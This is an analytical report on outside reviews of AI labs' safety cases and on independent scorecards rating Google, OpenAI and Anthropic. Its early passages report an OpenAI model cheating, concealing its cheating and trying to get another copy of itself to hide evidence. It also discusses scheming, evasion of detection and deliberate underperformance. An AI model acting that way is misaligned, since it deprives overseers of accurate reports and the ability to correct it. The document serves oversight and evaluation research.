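METR considered none of these figures robust. A company could have put "about 11 hours" in its safety report without writing anything false, and readers would not have known how unreliable the number was. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, which was the central question, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

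METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that since OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That concern is sensible, especially as one of the incidents OpenAI shared involved the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR added that an ordinary test before release can't settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

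### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also invites outsiders to criticise the arguments in its Risk Reports. METR has done so repeatedly since October 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 edition. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the outside review of its methods for gpt-oss. METR published a summary of that review in October 2025.

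In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of one section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to prove much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

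METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections to the report. Anthropic therefore let METR publish a criticism of its evidence and apparently acted on it.

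METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The blogger Zvi appears to refer to this review in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he writes that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

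The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and contains a more consequential disagreement. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Companies set such thresholds to trigger precautions before a danger arrives, so an outside opinion on whether a model has crossed one is more useful than general agreement that the risk is low.

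METR had extensive non-public data for this review. It also used the data for a wider study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

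Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also help other developers speed up, increasing the risks that worried METR. The argument about speed has some merit, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and readers cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

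### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers have also examined Google's reasoning in detail, mostly without the company's help. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument using a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months. Google clarified the main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

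Google argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so Google argues that it could not cause such harm by scheming.

The reviewers criticized both parts. Google had claimed that exceptional stealth is necessary because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks.

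CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but a model with hostile aims and the right access could make the same kind of change on purpose, and it would have to escape notice only once. This counterexample weakens Google's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would attempt such a change.

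The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on Google's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. This was partly because Google had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The criticism also matters for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google used poor results on similar tests to play down the outside testers' finding of deception.

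The reviewers praised Google for publishing the case and releasing the tests. They called the argument unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Because Google published its reasoning, anyone could criticize it without signing a contract or going through a redaction process.

But without Google's cooperation, the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment, so some of their complaints, such as the missing definition of severe harm, would matter less if it was an exploratory paper. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams at Google DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google could have answered both questions in a short email.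 The reviewers also had to work out their own account of how the model might cause harm. With closer contact, they wrote, they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

METR saw non-public material at Anthropic, and its criticism of the February report apparently led to corrections. In return, METR accepted Anthropic's right to redact, and readers have to take much of the evidence in METR's November study on trust. It is unconfirmed whether Google changed anything in response to Barrett and colleagues. Anyone can check their criticisms against Google's published paper, but only Google knows whether it has unpublished evidence that would answer them.

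## How independent scorecards rate the three companies

In July 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each got a C+ for how they assess their models' risks, although their outside testing differed a good deal. The grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. Researchers at Stanford University publish another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose.

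### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public material, such as safety reports, research papers and news stories, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, and gave it to a panel of seven experts on AI and AI policy.

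Each expert gave a company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one expert could base a risk assessment grade mainly on outside testing while another barely considered it. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

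The experts had a written description of each grade. In risk assessment, a B means robust assessments with "limited external review", and a C means partial assessments with "little external input". The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

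### The grades in two editions

The table compares the 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Winter 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| Overall, Summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment, Winter 2025 | B | B | C+ |
| Risk assessment, Summer 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
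| Information sharing, Winter 2025 | A- | B | C |
| Information sharing, Summer 2026 | B+ | B- | B- |

The 2026 edition gives OpenAI an overall C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of text. The C is probably right, because the institute seems to round down and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI and Google therefore share a grade even though their scores are near opposite ends of its range. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03 points, and over the same period two experts left the panel and one joined. A change that small is very weak evidence that OpenAI got worse.

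Google drew level with OpenAI and Anthropic in risk assessment because their grades fell. One possible reason for the fall is the lack of uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one for the flagship model assessed in the 2026 edition, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run such trials for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the lack of trials explains part of the fall, that part has little to do with outside testing.

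The institute still ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its "diverse engagement with external testing". It placed Google slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic because Google's model cards were less detailed.

### What the companies reported about outside testing

The panel's evidence on outside testing is more informative than its grades. The 2026 edition covers three models released between the matched rounds.

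| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | UK AISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Risks they tested | Hacking, misalignment | Biology, hacking, deception, jailbreaks | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
| Testers' ties to the company | Not specified | Described by organisation | Described in general terms |
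| Publication terms reported | Testers may publish after company review | Testers may publish freely about the released model, otherwise after review | Google publishes its own summary |
| Tests finished before broad internal use | Not specified | No | Not specified |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 scorecard counted no named outside testers for Google, two for Anthropic and nine for OpenAI. By mid-2026 Google was naming more testers than Anthropic, at least in its survey answers. Google's testers also covered weapons and manipulation, for which Anthropic listed no outside tester. But Google listed no government institute as a tester of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI listed two and Anthropic one.

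The institute added survey questions in 2026 about testers' ties to the companies. OpenAI, answering for each organisation, reported no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR and said that none of them materially depends on it commercially. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, but it reported no governance ties to any of the six. Google answered that it checks every tester's independence and that payment never depends on the conclusions. Anthropic gave no details, even though its one named tester is a government body that would have been easy to describe.

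Google's survey answer is the best available evidence on whether its testers can publish. The survey asked companies to select every publication arrangement that had applied, and two of the options allowed testers to publish for themselves. OpenAI selected both and Anthropic selected one. Google selected only the option that it had provided its own summary, and added that it has the final say on what its safety reports include. Google may not have mentioned every right its testers had, but its answer suggests that they could not publish their own reports on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

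### Independent review and the panel's criticism of Google

The institute treats independent review and outside testing as separate indicators. To meet the one for independent review, a company must commission outside experts to check whether its own dangerous capability tests were accurate, well designed and correctly interpreted. The 2026 entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

That may be less harsh on Anthropic than it seems. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report in May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, whereas the 2026 edition covers Opus 4.7. In the domain on safety frameworks, which covers companies' published policies, the panel did credit Anthropic for external reviews of its risk reports, so the same practice can raise a company's grade in one domain and be missing from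 another.

Reviewers criticised Google for having "no formal audit". The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google introduce one and specify who decides on releases, because it remains unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Such an audit would complement outside testing. If testers found that a model helps with cyberattacks, for example, an auditor could check whether Google then followed its own rules.

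In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also advised Google to ensure that outside evaluators are not "selectively chosen and compensated for". The objection to selective choice is stronger than the objection to payment, and it also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, since all three companies pick their testers. Few specialists can afford to work for free, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual outside audits from 2028, lets a developer pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Google says its payments to testers meet that condition.

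### How different testing can earn the same grade

Outside testing before release is one of six indicators in the risk assessment domain. The others cover a company's own tests, its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, uplift trials, independent review and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. The experts don't grade these indicators separately, but suppose that one did and gave them equal weight. (The scores below are invented.)

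| Indicator | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Drawing out full abilities | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Uplift trials | 0 | 2.0 |
| Independent review | 0 | 0 |
| Outside testing before release | 4.0 | 0 |
| Bug bounties | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 2.33 (C+) | 2.33 (C+) |

A company with excellent outside testing and a company with none can both get a C+ for risk assessment. Outside testing affects the overall grade even less. With equal weights, raising a company from an F to an A on outside testing would add 0.67 points to its risk assessment score and only 0.11 to its overall score. For comparison, OpenAI led Google by 0.27 points overall in 2026.

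Google gives bug bounty hunters more freedom to publish than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it apparently gives its pre-release testers less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products and lets almost anyone take part. Researchers decide when to publish their findings, though Google expects advance notice. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Both OpenAI and Anthropic choose who can participate and require non-disclosure agreements.

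### Credit for answering a survey

Five companies answered the Winter 2025 survey. Cumming (2025) called this "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the results. The institute listed Google's participation among its progress highlights. Taking part is also an indicator in the information sharing domain, so a company can benefit both from answering and from the facts in its answers.

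This rewards useful openness, but it can make a company's safety reports look better than they are. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety tests. Google selected the answer that it had changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. In the same answer, it explained that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card did not mention them. It pointed instead to the fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model. The evidence sheet for the panel nevertheless credited Google with describing all the changes. (In the published survey, the institute also appears to have printed Google's answer in OpenAI's column by mistake.)

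A company can also draw criticism by answering frankly. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, as had happened with GPT-5. The institute criticised this and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Google and Anthropic left the question blank and received no such recommendation, although their testers may have finished just as late. If companies expect frank answers to be criticised and blank ones to be overlooked, they have a reason to leave awkward questions unanswered.

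The Winter 2025 edition covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, so it does not reflect the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The Summer 2026 edition covers later updates, but much of its evidence on Google's outside testing comes from the Gemini 3 Pro report. Both editions predate Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements for embedded evaluators. Google's C+ therefore cannot reflect the company's report on Argon.

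### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) uses a stricter method. For each indicator, its researchers ask the developer a question, compare the answer with a published standard, give either one point or zero, and briefly explain the score. This makes the scores easier to check than a panel's averages.

Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on outside evaluation in the December 2025 edition are unconfirmed, but scores on other subjects show how the method works. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned 5 of 20 points for disclosure about the data used to build its models. It got no point for describing how it acquires data, partly because it wrote "for example", which left unclear whether the description was complete. By that standard, Google's December 2025 list of testers for Gemini 3, which ended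 with "and more", would probably not count as complete either.

One of the 20 indicators covers outside access to training data, not to the model. A developer normally earns the point by naming at least one financially independent organisation that can see the data. Google declined to answer, citing security, and got no point. The researchers might have accepted a reason for withholding narrowly defined parts of the data, but Google withheld the information altogether.

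Under Stanford CRFM's method, a developer can earn points by admitting to poor practice. For example, it gets the point for disclosing data workers' pay and conditions even if it says it doesn't know what they are. The Future of Life Institute's panel judges both what a company does and what it discloses. A company that published a full account of weak outside testing could therefore reasonably get a good rating from Stanford and a bad one from the panel.

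### Other ratings and the raters' own positions

The Future of Life Institute points to two related projects. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch evaluates companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025. It is unconfirmed whether either project scores outside testing separately. If their ratings agreed with the AI Safety Index, that would support the index less than it seems, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in one domain and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in another.

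SaferAI's subject is also some distance from outside testing, since a company may do more or less testing than its framework promises.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and does not present its index as neutral. It writes that it wants to make companies' practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. One panel member, David Krueger, was a founding research director at UK AISI, which tests models from all three companies. That experience may help him understand such testing better than most, but he might also value UK AISI's involvement more than another expert would.

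The institute's position probably lowers its grades for every company, since none has scored above a C+ overall in either edition. It could also affect how the three companies rank, because their politics count towards the result. Reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on AI safety policy and found OpenAI and Google more hostile to regulation. People can reasonably care about that difference, but some of Anthropic's 0.65-point overall lead over Google may come from lobbying and public statements rather than from how either company tests its models.
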